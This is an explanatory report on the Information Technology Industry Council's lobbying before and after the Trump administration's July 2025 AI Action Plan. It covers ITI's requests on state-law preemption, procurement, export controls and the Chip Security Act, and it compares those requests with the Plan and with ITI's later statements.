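# The Information Technology Industry Council's response to the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan

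## What is ITI, and what did it ask the White House for in early 2025?

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) is a trade association in Washington that lobbies governments for technology companies. Makers of office appliances founded it in Chicago in 1916, and it took its present name in 1994. Jason Oxman is its president and chief executive. ITI is separate from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank.

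On July 23, 2025, the White House released "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" (the Plan), its strategy for keeping the United States ahead in artificial intelligence. Oxman welcomed the Plan in a short statement, which the White House reprinted in a collection of favorable reactions, *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025). Over the previous seven months or so, ITI had told two administrations what it wanted from federal AI policy. It had written to the Biden White House about chip exports, answered the Trump White House's request for ideas for the Plan in March 2025, and sent further recommendations on AI research in May.

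### The members and their interests

ITI had 80 member companies in September 2025, two months after the Plan's release, according to its letter to the leaders of both parties in Congress (ITI, 2025). Senior vice president Mike Flynn gave the same number to the Senate Banking Committee on June 11, 2026. The members include chipmakers, cloud providers, developers of AI applications and "frontier" labs, which build the most capable models, according to *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Nvidia are members. Anthropic was one until September 2026, when it left because ITI opposed three chip-export bills, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

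In the same letter to Congress, ITI called itself "consensus-driven" and said that its positions were the collective opinion of its members, not the view of any single company. ITI's requests are therefore weak evidence of what an individual member such as Nvidia or Microsoft wants. Working by consensus also presumably leads ITI to favor requests that few members would oppose.

Lobbyists and officials often describe the industry as an "AI stack", the layers of technology that AI depends on. ITI counts five layers: infrastructure (chips, data centers and energy), data, model development, applications, and a layer of governance, security and trust that runs through all the others. Because ITI has members throughout the stack, its main policy argument, as Flynn argued it, is that a rule aimed at one layer will affect the rest. He said a regulation on AI models, for example, would change how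 cloud companies divide computing power among their customers and how many data centers they plan, which would then change the market for chips and the machines that make them.

The dependence described in this argument is real, and it explains why ITI lobbies on chip exports, federal purchasing and state law at once. The argument is also convenient for an association that wants a say on every layer.

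Exports matter most directly to chipmakers. The US semiconductor industry made about three-quarters of its 2023 sales outside the United States, according to a figure Flynn took from the industry's own association. Cloud companies also have a stake, since they use those chips in data centers abroad and rent out the computing power.

Federal purchasing matters because the government is a large customer whose terms can affect companies well beyond a single contract. After a procurement dispute, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. ITI, whose members include the major Anthropic backers Amazon and Nvidia, wrote a letter expressing concern, according to Telecomlive's *AI safeguards*.

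The exposure to state law is simpler. A company that sells the same model or application in every state has to comply with each state's rules, which also affects its suppliers through its orders.

### From the January order to the July Plan

President Trump signed Executive Order 14179 on January 23, 2025, three days after taking office. The order set a policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave officials about six months to write an action plan for achieving it.

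On February 6 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published a request for information, a formal notice inviting public comment before officials write a policy. OSTP ran the request with the coordination office of the federal Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) program. They asked academics, companies, industry groups and state, local and tribal governments to propose "priority actions" for the Plan by March 15 (Federal Register, 2025).

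When OSTP asked for input, the administration had already said that one purpose of the Plan was to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from holding back private companies' work on AI. A trade group asking for light regulation was therefore asking for something the administration had said it wanted.

NITRD (2025) published the comments online in a release dated April 24. After removing duplicates and off-topic submissions, it counted 10,068 responses, nearly all from individuals. Companies, nonprofits, academics, professional associations and non-federal governments filed about 755, according to *AI in every home*, an analysis by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). ITI was thus one of several hundred organizations, and many of the others wanted similar things, so it is hard to credit any line of the Plan to ITI alone.

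The White House built the Plan around three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. According to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, the main initiatives included faster permits for data centers, chip factories and energy projects, and "full stack" export packages that would bundle American hardware, models and software for allied countries. Trump signed three executive orders alongside the Plan. One was meant to speed up federal permitting of data centers. Another set up a program to promote the export packages, now called the American AI Exports Program. The third restricted federal agencies' purchases of what the administration called "woke AI", meaning models it regarded as ideologically biased. ITI's members had money at stake in exports and federal purchasing, which two of the orders covered,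 but none of the orders addressed state AI laws.

### The March submission

The only account of ITI's March submission found so far is MeriTalk's *Tech Leaders Tell Trump to Keep AI Regulations Light*, a news article that also covers a filing from another industry group, the Alliance for Digital Innovation (ADI). What follows is based on that article, not on ITI's own text. The article mistakenly says that the two groups wrote to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, while the official notice shows that the comments were for OSTP. This mistake does not affect the ITI quotations, but it is a reason to trust them more than the article's paraphrases. In places the article also reports the two groups' views together, so ITI's own wording is lost.

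**A federal framework.** ITI praised the administration's commitment to a largely deregulatory approach and asked for a "holistic framework to support both innovation and investment in the technology" that would also limit overregulation. MeriTalk gives no detail on what the framework would contain. ADI was more specific: it wanted rules only for AI systems with a significant legal or safety impact on people, not for routine business uses such as cybersecurity. MeriTalk describes the two groups' sentiments as similar, but that is not enough to conclude that ITI wanted the same limit.

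ITI urged the administration to work with Congress on AI regulation that would preempt, or override, state laws on the same subject. It warned that without federal action, "a tidal wave of state legislative activity" could undermine the administration's goals of avoiding overregulation and promoting American technology.

ITI wanted less regulation, but it asked for a federal law because one national law can leave companies with fewer rules in total if it displaces fifty possible state laws. ITI needed Congress for this because a president generally cannot override state law by executive order alone.

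MeriTalk does not report what the federal law would require, which determines how much ITI was asking for. Congress could replace state rules with national duties for AI companies, or it could bar states from regulating, with little or nothing to replace their rules. Both are preemption and would save companies compliance costs, but they would leave people harmed by an AI system in very different positions. The difference mattered in March 2025 because there was no federal AI statute to fall back on. Some states, including Colorado and Utah, had passed AI laws that MeriTalk describes as narrowly tailored, so ITI's "tidal wave" warning was mostly about bills still to come.

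Like ITI, several businesses and industry groups that published their comments preferred a law from Congress to a patchwork of state laws, according to IAPP's *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI action plan*.

**Federal procurement.** Both groups asked the government to simplify how it buys AI so that agencies could adopt new systems faster. They argued that this would also spur innovation by bringing in newer suppliers. The article attributes specific proposals only to ADI, which called for wider use of micro-purchases, which are small purchases that agencies can make with little paperwork, and of simplified procedures for contracts below a set value. It is unclear whether ITI asked for the same tools.

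On AI security, ITI wanted the administration to support cryptography and secure ways of training models, according to MeriTalk. These would help protect AI systems from "adversarial attacks", in which someone feeds a model manipulated data or inputs to make it fail. ITI also wanted support for AI tools that detect threats, because attackers were using AI too. It added that AI built into defense systems could provide automated security that adapts to new threats. Some of ITI's members sell such products, so the request was partly meant to bring them customers.

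To address a shortage of AI workers, ITI recommended supporting AI education and reskilling and giving companies incentives to invest in training. It also wanted academia, industry and government to work together on a "robust AI talent pipeline". The article mentions partnerships between industry and universities mainly as a way to build that pipeline, although both groups also credited public-private partnerships with driving research.

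ITI and ADI both asked for better access to federal datasets. They wanted agencies to digitize their records and put them into standard formats while protecting people's privacy. MeriTalk does not report why the groups wanted the data. Training models is one obvious use, and standard formats would make it easier to sell AI tools to the agencies that hold the records.

The framework's contents are unknown. In MeriTalk's account, everything else ITI requested was for the government to do, buy or fund something, or to stop the states from doing something. None of these requests would put a new duty on ITI's members, which is normal for a trade association, and the administration had asked for ideas of this kind.

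### The May response on research

OSTP opened a second request for information on April 29, 2025, this time for an update of the National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan, last revised in 2023. It wanted to identify research for the federal government to support over the next three to five years, particularly work that companies were unlikely to do because it promised no "immediate commercial returns" (quoted in Mondaq's *White House Advances Development of New Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*). Comments were due on May 29.

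ITI announced its response on the day of the deadline. Its leading recommendation, according to ExecutiveGov's *ITI Responds to White House AI R&D Strategic Plan RFI*, was that the administration prioritize long-term investment in AI research. This suits ITI's members because companies at every level of the stack can use the results of basic research, but each has little reason to pay for work that its competitors could also use.

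According to the April notice in the Federal Register (2025), OSTP would also consider the responses to the Action Plan request when it updated the research strategy, so ITI's March submission counted toward both documents.

### Export controls and the AI Diffusion Rule

MeriTalk's article doesn't mention any ITI position on energy, permitting or export controls, the rules that restrict or require a license for selling certain technology abroad. ITI may still have raised these subjects, because the article is only a short summary of two filings. Flynn's testimony shows that by June 2026 ITI wanted grid investment and a comprehensive permitting bill, but it can't establish what ITI wrote in March 2025.

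ITI's view of export controls in early 2025 is much better documented, because it had just spent the winter opposing the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, published the rule on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The rule expanded controls on advanced chips and on model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model), and set new security requirements for storing the chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The industry was most alarmed by the rule's caps on how much computing power companies could sell to many countries, including some US partners.

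ITI signed three letters against the rule in under four weeks. ITI and four other associations sent the earliest and most detailed one to two senior Biden aides on December 20, 2024. In that letter, SIIA's *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework* (2024), the groups argued that countries under a cap would turn to other suppliers, including Chinese ones. They also doubted that anyone could enforce the caps, because exporters would have to add up worldwide sales, including their foreign competitors', and BIS lacked the staff to license and monitor sales worldwide. The government had not yet published the text, so the associations relied on reports of a draft.

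On January 7, Oxman wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, asking her to issue any such controls as a proposed rule so that the public could comment first (Freifeld, Reuters, *Tech group urges US to halt rule that would limit global access*). BIS instead issued an interim final rule, which lets an agency skip prior public comment. The day the rule was published, ITI and five other groups wrote to Biden. Their letter, NFTC's *Export Controls Rulemaking* (2025), is almost entirely about procedure. The groups complained that officials had not consulted industry and that the incoming administration would have to deal with any mistakes, despite having had no part in making them. They asked Biden to stop issuing such last-minute rules, including one they expected on high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips.

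The procedural complaint was accurate, although the public did get to comment after the rule was published. Anthropic took the opposite side in one of those comments, *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), filed on April 29. The company called the rule essential to competing with China and curbing chip smuggling, and urged the Trump administration to keep and strengthen it. Both camps said they wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, but they disagreed about whether the greater danger was capped countries buying Chinese chips or uncapped sales letting American chips leak to China.

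Neither side's predictions were tested, because on May 13, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it (Reed Smith, *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025). When ITI filed its submission in March, the rule was still on the books and the new administration had not announced what it would do with it. ITI probably mentioned the rule in that submission, but this is a guess. By the time the Plan came out in July, the rule was not being enforced and BIS had said that it would write a replacement.

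## What did ITI praise in the Plan, and what did it leave unmentioned?

Jason Oxman's statement on the Plan (the July statement) is four sentences, about 130 words. He praised the administration's support for energy and infrastructure, for exports of American AI, and for wider use of AI in government and business. He raised no objections, and the closest he came to a reservation was a final request that the government invest in its own technology and draw on the industry's expertise. He did not mention deregulation, state AI laws, tighter enforcement of export controls, or the new rule against ideological bias in the AI that federal agencies buy.

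### The White House's copy of the statement

The only full text of ITI's statement found so far is in the collection of favorable reactions that the White House released on July 24, the day after the Plan. Many of the more than 50 entries come from technology companies and their associations, but the collection also includes the National Mining Association, American Beverage and a group representing oil and gas workers. It leaves out critics, including the more than 80 labor, environmental, civil rights and other groups that MeriTalk reported had signed a rival "People's AI Action Plan". The White House counted ITI's statement as support by including it, which is a fair reading of the statement.

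MeriTalk also quoted Oxman, and its quotations match the first two sentences of the White House's copy of his statement. That copy is the only source for the last two sentences.

The White House marked cuts in several other entries with an ellipsis. ITI's entry has none, but the White House did not mark every cut. In *President Trump's AI Action Plan Meets the Moment*, a statement for a think tank affiliated with ITIF (not ITI), Omaar warned that Americans would not support the effort until they saw gains such as lower energy bills and better healthcare. The White House reprinted Omaar's praise but dropped the paragraph containing the warning, without marking the cut. It also left out a request from the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), which MeriTalk quoted, that the administration make sure schools had the resources they needed.

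Other unmarked cuts were harmless. The White House removed the closing paragraph, on the importance of AI adoption, from the Business Software Alliance's release, *White House AI Action Plan Helps Further AI Adoption* (2025). It kept Anthropic's call for strong export controls, so it was not removing every reservation. ITI's entry opens with general praise and ends with a passage on future implementation, as a whole press statement normally would, so it is probably complete or nearly so. Still, if ITI's original had a sentence on state laws, for example, this copy might not include it.

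### Energy and infrastructure

Oxman began by calling the Plan a blueprint for "a new era of U.S. AI dominance", the same vocabulary Trump used in his January order. Oxman's specific praise began in the second sentence, with energy production and infrastructure development "to power AI's growth".

Most of the matching provisions are in the Plan's second pillar. The White House argued there that American energy capacity had stagnated since the 1970s while China quickly built out its grid, according to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy in an online archive of AI policies. The White House also argued that the permitting system made it almost impossible to build data centers, chip factories and power plants as fast as AI required.

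Several of the Plan's remedies would shorten environmental reviews. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of projects they fund or approve. The White House wanted new "categorical exclusions" for data centers, which would exempt certain kinds of work from detailed study because they normally do no significant harm. More data centers and the energy projects that serve them would go through FAST-41, a process that coordinates the timetable for large projects' federal permits. Agencies would also consider a nationwide Clean Water Act permit, so that developers whose sites affect streams or wetlands would not each need their own. They would look for federal land where companies could build data centers and power plants.

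As a security condition on these measures, the White House wanted the domestic AI computing stack to use American products and wanted to keep foreign adversaries' technology out of the energy and telecommunications systems that support AI.

For the grid, the White House recommended keeping power plants from closing too early, using backup power when demand peaks, and getting more electricity through existing lines. It also wanted faster connections for "dispatchable" sources, which operators can turn on when needed. It named enhanced geothermal, nuclear fission and nuclear fusion as new sources but did not mention wind or solar.

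Oxman named no energy source. In the same White House collection, the National Mining Association took the Plan as an acknowledgment that coal plants were essential to American leadership in AI. Oxman's statement does not show whether ITI wanted coal power or just more electricity.

The grid recommendations are also less definite than the permitting ones. The White House assigned none of the four to a particular agency, and one calls for another plan, a "strategic blueprint" for energy. Oxman was therefore praising the priority given to the grid more than a specific program for improving it.

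The second pillar also covers the factories and workers that data centers depend on. The Commerce Department would drop "extraneous policy requirements" from the chip factory projects it subsidizes, and several departments would support training for electricians, heating and cooling technicians and other trades. "Infrastructure development" is broad enough to include both, though Oxman did not discuss either specifically.

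### Exports of the full stack

Oxman next praised the administration for supporting exports of "the full stack of American AI technologies" to partners and allies. The White House included technical standards in the stack and wanted to sell it to every country willing to join "America's AI alliance".

This section of the Plan recommended only one action, but it was concrete. Through what is now the American AI Exports Program, the Commerce Department would invite groups of companies to propose packages and select among them. The State Department and several agencies that promote or finance trade, including the Export-Import Bank, would then help the selected groups make deals that met U.S.-approved security requirements.

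The White House reasoned that if the United States did not meet foreign demand for AI, other countries would turn to its rivals. ITI had made much the same argument against the AI Diffusion Rule, so of everything Oxman praised, exports have the clearest link to ITI's earlier lobbying.

The packages also suit ITI's membership, since one successful full-stack bid could bring business to several members. The amount of business was hard to estimate in July 2025 because the White House had not said in the Plan which countries would qualify, how strict the security requirements would be or how much public financing the packages would get.

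### Adoption in business and government

Oxman's third subject was faster adoption of AI "across the public and private sectors". He mentioned adoption again in his next sentence, but not energy or exports.

In the Plan, the White House argued that slow adoption, especially by large, established organizations, was now the main bottleneck, rather than a lack of models or tools. It gave healthcare as an example of a slow sector and blamed distrust of the technology, complicated regulation and a lack of clear standards for managing risk.

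For businesses, the Plan recommended "regulatory sandboxes", where companies can test products under a regulator's supervision with some rules relaxed. Regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration and the Securities and Exchange Commission would set them up, and participants would have to share their data and results openly. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, would bring companies and researchers together to develop national AI standards for fields such as healthcare, energy and agriculture. It would also measure how much AI raises productivity on realistic tasks in those fields.

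The recommendations for government were more direct. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, would manage a "procurement toolbox" that let any agency choose among several AI models that complied with privacy and transparency laws. Agencies would have to ensure, "to the maximum extent practicable", that all employees whose work could benefit from advanced language models had access to them and training in their use. The Defense Department would list office and operational tasks to automate with AI and try to make each switch permanent once it worked.

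These measures would mean sales for ITI's members, and the toolbox relates to ITI's March request for simpler purchasing. The measures could also bring obligations, because the White House wanted the Defense Department to sign agreements with cloud companies giving the department priority access to their computing power in a national emergency. Such an agreement could force a company to put the department ahead of its other customers at short notice. Oxman neither welcomed this provision nor objected to it.

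### Directives to agencies and the closing request

In the third sentence Oxman welcomed the Plan's "key directives for agencies" and "clear U.S. policy objectives". The remark about directives is accurate, since SIIA (2025) counted more than 90 directions to federal agencies in the Plan's 28 pages and pointed out that the White House had not called for any legislation there. Clear objectives help companies that have to plan data centers years ahead. But Oxman praised the objectives as a group, so the sentence isn't evidence that ITI agreed with any one of them.

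Oxman made only one request in the statement. In the fourth sentence, he encouraged policymakers "to invest in modernizing government technology" and to use the industry's expertise as agencies carried out the Plan.

One could take this as a hint that something was missing. The White House's web page for *America's AI Action Plan* lists 30 section headings, and none is about replacing agencies' old computer systems, which can make new AI tools hard to install. Investment on that scale would also need money from Congress. Axios' *What we're hearing on the AI action plan* (2025), a roundup published the day after the release, listed the appropriations process among the things to watch.

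Still, Oxman did not say that the Plan fell short on this or anything else. ITI's members sell the technology that a modernizing government would buy, and they employ the experts he wanted officials to consult, so his sentence is better understood as a request for business and influence than as a criticism.

### What Oxman did not mention

Oxman did not mention several of the Plan's recommendations. In the first section, on removing "red tape and onerous regulation", the White House told agencies to find and repeal rules that unnecessarily hindered AI. It also ordered a review of Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigations begun under Biden and asked agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal funds. Another section said the government should contract with developers of advanced language models only if they kept their systems "free from top-down ideological bias".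 The third pillar, besides promoting exports, included stricter enforcement of the controls on AI chips.

ITI's silence on deregulation is the most surprising omission, because ITI had praised the administration's deregulatory approach in March and several other associations raised the subject on the day of the release. The bluntest statement was the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Commends White House AI Action Plan* (2025), in which policy chief Neil Bradley complained of "conflicting state-level laws and activist-driven overreach". TechNet, a network of technology executives, praised the removal of "regulatory barriers to innovation". NetChoice, which represents online businesses, applauded "regulatory humility" and the review of the FTC's investigations. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025) noted that the White House had directed the government to limit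 overly restrictive state and federal AI rules.

BSA's statement was closer to ITI's. BSA chief executive Victoria Espinel focused on AI adoption and welcomed simpler federal procurement. She also supported the standards and evaluation work of NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. BSA did not mention deregulation or state laws, and neither did SIIA in the remarks the White House and MeriTalk quoted.

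ITI was therefore in the minority on deregulation, though not alone. Leaving out state laws was more common. Of these six associations, only the Chamber and CCIA mentioned them. About three weeks earlier, the Senate had voted 99–1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, so an association that wanted to override those laws had a reason to avoid the subject for a while. It is unknown whether ITI reasoned this way.

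None of the six mentioned the rule on ideological bias or the stricter enforcement of chip controls in the available parts of their statements, so ITI was not unusual in leaving them out.

Some supporters of the Plan voiced reservations, so a friendly statement could include them. ACT | The App Association's *Statement on the White House’s Announced AI Action Plan* (2025), written for small software companies, supported many of the priorities but argued that officials should pair cutting red tape with commitments to oversight. It also called for more help for small companies competing abroad. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group praised much of the Plan, but its representative Peter Leroe-Muñoz told Axios that the language of the order on "woke" AI was "ambiguous" and would not help companies comply.

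ITI could have objected but chose not to. Its silence is weak evidence of agreement, because a 130-word press statement leaves out most things. Even on a generous count, the three subjects Oxman praised cover about nine of the Plan's 30 sections. He also left out things ITI wanted, such as the support for worker training it had requested in March. The Plan has a whole section on this subject, including Treasury guidance that would let employers reimburse some AI training tax-free. TechNet, BSA, SIIA and ACT all praised the Plan's attention to workers.

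For comparison, SIIA did not mention export controls in its brief quoted remarks on the Plan, though it had fairly detailed views on enforcement. Its newsletter for the same month listed export controls "to mitigate diversion" among the parts of the Plan that it had long supported, and reported its concerns about a bill that would require tracking mechanisms in chips.

ITI's July statement also didn't mention a federal approach to regulation, although ITI asked for one both before and after it. The first request was in its March submission. Smith (2025), in *ITI Calls for Unified Federal Framework to Streamline AI Regulation*, reported in October that ITI had sent OSTP detailed recommendations for a coordinated federal framework. ITI later opposed new restrictions on chip exports, so its silence on exports in July may have hidden some disagreement with the White House. Members that sell language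 models to the government would have to comply with the rule on ideological bias, which gave ITI a reason to worry about vague wording but also a reason to avoid a dispute with a customer. The July statement doesn't show which reason mattered more.

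## Which of ITI's requests did the Plan meet, and what did ITI press for next?

The Plan met, at least in part, most of the ITI requests that federal agencies could carry out under their existing powers, such as support for worker training and AI security. ITI had also urged the administration to seek an act of Congress overriding state AI laws, but the Plan did not call for one. ITI repeated that request in October and December 2025. In June 2026 it asked the Senate to write the Plan's export program into law, and it criticized a bill that would make companies track exported AI chips.

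Most of the requests in the table come from MeriTalk's account of the March submission. The research request comes from ExecutiveGov's account of ITI's May response, and the exports row is based on the letters ITI signed against the AI Diffusion Rule. The column on the Plan uses the text in AGORA. The table has no row for energy because ITI's position on it before July 2025 is unknown.

| Subject | ITI's request before July 2025 | In the Plan | In the July statement |
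|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | A federal law that preempts them | Agencies weigh a state's AI rules when awarding some funds | Nothing |
| Procurement | Simpler, faster buying of AI | A shared "toolbox" for choosing among models | Praise for faster adoption; a request to modernize government technology |
| Workforce | AI education, reskilling, incentives for employers | AI skills in federal training programs, retraining funds, tax-free reimbursement | Nothing |
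| AI security | Cryptography, secure training, AI threat detection | Robustness research, a center for sharing threat information | Nothing |
| Federal data | Digitized records, standard formats, privacy protection | Quality standards for scientific data, secure access to restricted data | Nothing |
| Research | Long-term investment | Priority for AI research, with no amounts | Nothing |
| Exports | No Biden-era caps on computing power sold abroad | Export promotion and stricter enforcement, with no country caps | Praise for the promotion |

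The Plan matches ITI's requests most closely on workforce. ITI wanted incentives for companies to train people in AI, and the Treasury guidance on tax-free reimbursement provides one. On AI security, the White House worried about the same kind of attacks as ITI but did not mention cryptography.

The Plan matches ITI's request on federal data less closely, because its data section mostly covers scientific and statistical data and does not mention digitizing ordinary files.

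The Plan also only partly met ITI's requests on procurement. The toolbox would make it easier for an agency to pick a model, but the one change the White House recommended to procurement guidelines added a condition, the rule on ideological bias. According to Smith, ITI was still asking in October for streamlined purchasing and faster approval of commercial AI tools.

### State laws and the failed moratorium

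Shortly before the White House released the Plan, the Senate rejected a ten-year block on state AI regulation, which was close to what ITI wanted. Republicans had put the block into the 2025 budget bill, and the Senate's version tied it to an optional $500 million program for AI infrastructure. States that took part would keep their general laws, such as those on privacy and children's online safety, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI*, a collection of supportive statements.

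That collection includes a statement from ITI, which backed the $500 million program and called for "a predictable national framework". The published excerpt does not contain the word "moratorium", which the Consumer Technology Association, the National Retail Federation and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce all used. The committee marked a cut in ITI's statement, so ITI may have used the word there. Either way, ITI was urging senators to keep a provision designed to pause state AI laws.

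On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision. Its opponents included a bipartisan coalition of state attorneys general, scores of consumer groups and lawmakers from both parties, according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*.

Three weeks later, the White House used the Plan to press the states without going through Congress. Agencies that award discretionary funds for AI would consider each state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding if the state's rules might make the award less effective. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would evaluate whether state AI rules interfered with its duties under the Communications Act of 1934. The White House also said the federal government should not interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws", but it did not say which laws were prudent and which were burdensome.

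This falls well short of preemption, which would make a conflicting state law unenforceable. Under the funding clause, companies still have to comply with the state law, but the state may lose some federal money. The clause applies only to discretionary AI funding, and only where the state's rules might hinder the award's effectiveness. A state that receives little of this money could ignore the clause, and a later president could withdraw it. The FCC review might have led to preemption, since a federal agency can sometimes override state rules in its own field, but the White House asked only for an evaluation.

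Outside groups disagreed about how much the clause mattered. The American Action Forum, a think tank, saw the Plan as part of a growing effort to preempt state laws but argued that its meaningful steps would be unenforceable unless Congress acted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center was more alarmed, arguing in *Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025) that the White House had revived elements of the defeated moratorium. The comparison is fair with respect to method, because the Senate's version of the moratorium also used money to persuade states. Unlike the Plan, however, that version asked participating states for a definite pause.

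### ITI's renewed push for preemption

The Plan's first recommendation was that OSTP ask the public which federal regulations were holding back AI. OSTP (2025) published that request on September 26, with comments due by October 27. ITI's response addressed state laws as well as federal rules. It warned that more than 1,000 state bills introduced in 2025 had created "regulatory fragmentation" and raised compliance costs, according to Smith. ITI urged the administration to work with Congress on a unified, risk-based federal standard that would preempt state rules.

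Companies only have to comply with bills that pass, so the number of bills is better evidence of what ITI feared than of the burden its members already faced.

MeriTalk had also described the rules ITI and ADI wanted in March as "risk-based". The term usually means stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm, so ITI may have been willing to accept some federal requirements in exchange for preemption. ITI also wanted agencies to revisit several older AI policies, including the voluntary commitments companies had made under Biden.

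Courtney Lang, ITI's vice president of policy, presented the recommendations as a way to meet the Plan's "ambitious goals." ITI thus used the Plan to argue for a law that the White House had not called for in it.

Late in 2025, House Republicans tried again to pass a moratorium, this time through the annual defense bill, but failed. On December 10, Oxman urged Trump and Congress to establish a "clear, preemptive national framework" so that businesses would not face fifty regulatory regimes, according to MLex's *Information Technology Industry Council calls for state AI law preemption, US 'standard'* (2025).

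Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws the next day. According to the law firm Baker Botts, it set up a process for identifying "onerous" state laws, challenging them in court, restricting funds to states that kept them and working toward federal preemption. The lawsuits went well beyond the Plan, but they could succeed only if a court found that a state law conflicted with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. Oxman had appealed to Congress as well as to Trump, which suggests he did not expect an order to be enough.

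ITI's reactions to the signed order and to the legislative framework that the White House released on March 20, 2026, are unknown. The framework came much closer than the Plan to what ITI had requested. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, points out that the White House explicitly called on Congress to legislate, which it had not done in the Plan or the orders that followed.

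*White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026) describes the recommendations as nonbinding and the preemption of state law as "targeted". The White House wanted to keep states out of "areas better suited to the federal government", which would leave other areas to them. ITI had asked for one national standard, so it may have wanted broader preemption.

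In June, House members from both parties proposed the Great American AI Act, which would have preempted state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A week later, Flynn testified to the Senate Banking Committee without asking for preemption. That omission is weak evidence that ITI had lost interest in preemption, because the committee handles export controls and much of the testimony was about trade.

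Consumer groups wanted a different kind of federal law. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) published a letter whose signers said they were "not against a national approach to AI" but wanted a federal minimum that states could build on. A minimum would help people in states with weak laws, but it would also leave companies with up to fifty sets of rules, which was ITI's original complaint.

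The dispute was still open in late November 2026, when EPIC argued that no president or agency could erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). ITI's repeated appeals to Congress suggest that it also saw limits to executive action, though it wanted the opposite result.

On December 7, 2026, ITI (2026) proposed a federal safety framework for frontier AI to the incoming Congress, calling it a unified regulatory approach. In March 2025, ITI had put more emphasis on avoiding overregulation. The midterm elections may explain some of the change. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Athena Smith (2026) wrote that the elections would not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. After Democratic gains, a bill that removed state rules without replacing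 them would presumably have been less likely to pass.

### Exports and the Chip Security Act

The Plan coupled export promotion with stricter enforcement of chip controls. Officials would work with industry to "explore" using new and existing location verification features on advanced AI chips to make sure the chips were not in "countries of concern". That wording commits officials to looking into location verification but does not require chipmakers to build it in. The Commerce Department would also work with intelligence officials to find out where smugglers were diverting chips, and would increase checks on how buyers in high-risk countries used them.

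ITI wanted export promotion to be permanent, so Flynn asked Congress to write the American AI Exports Program into law by passing H.R. 6996, the Full AI Stack Export Promotion Act. Trump had created the program by executive order, and a later president could end it the same way. A statute would be harder to undo, which matters to companies negotiating multiyear deals.

Flynn's main objection on enforcement was to the Chip Security Act, which predates the Plan. Reuters (2025) reported that eight House members from both parties introduced the bill on May 15, 2025. It would require companies such as Nvidia to include location-verification technology in AI chips before exporting them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*.

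The committee's text would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's wording, which allows software, hardware or physical measures, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. The strictest option is a "ping", a signal from the chip that gives its location.

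The sponsors' first argument is about smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) gives an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. House Foreign Affairs Committee chairman Brian Mast said that if the United States was going to export such chips, it needed confidence that they would not reach the Chinese military (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

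The sponsors also made a commercial argument. In March 2026, after prosecutors indicted employees of the server maker Super Micro Computer in a smuggling case, Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. They conceded that "no tool is foolproof" but argued that better protection against diversion would let American companies sell with "greater peace of mind and open new markets".

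Flynn expected the reverse. He told the senators that allies already had what he considered unfounded concerns about the security and reliability of American technology, and cited a European Union proposal driven by fear of an American "kill switch". He argued that a tracking mandate "would create the impression of deepening U.S. government control". He accepted that companies sometimes have "valid commercial reasons" to verify a chip's location, but objected to the government requiring it.

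ITI was therefore opposing a bill rather than the Plan. The bill would make location verification a legal requirement, while the White House had only wanted to explore it. Representative John Moolenaar, one of the sponsors, was thus only partly right when he said that the bill would advance the Plan by putting location verification into effect.

The Semiconductor Industry Association objected on different grounds, calling the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia had put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Feasibility would not answer ITI's objection, because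 foreign customers might distrust even a tracking system that works.

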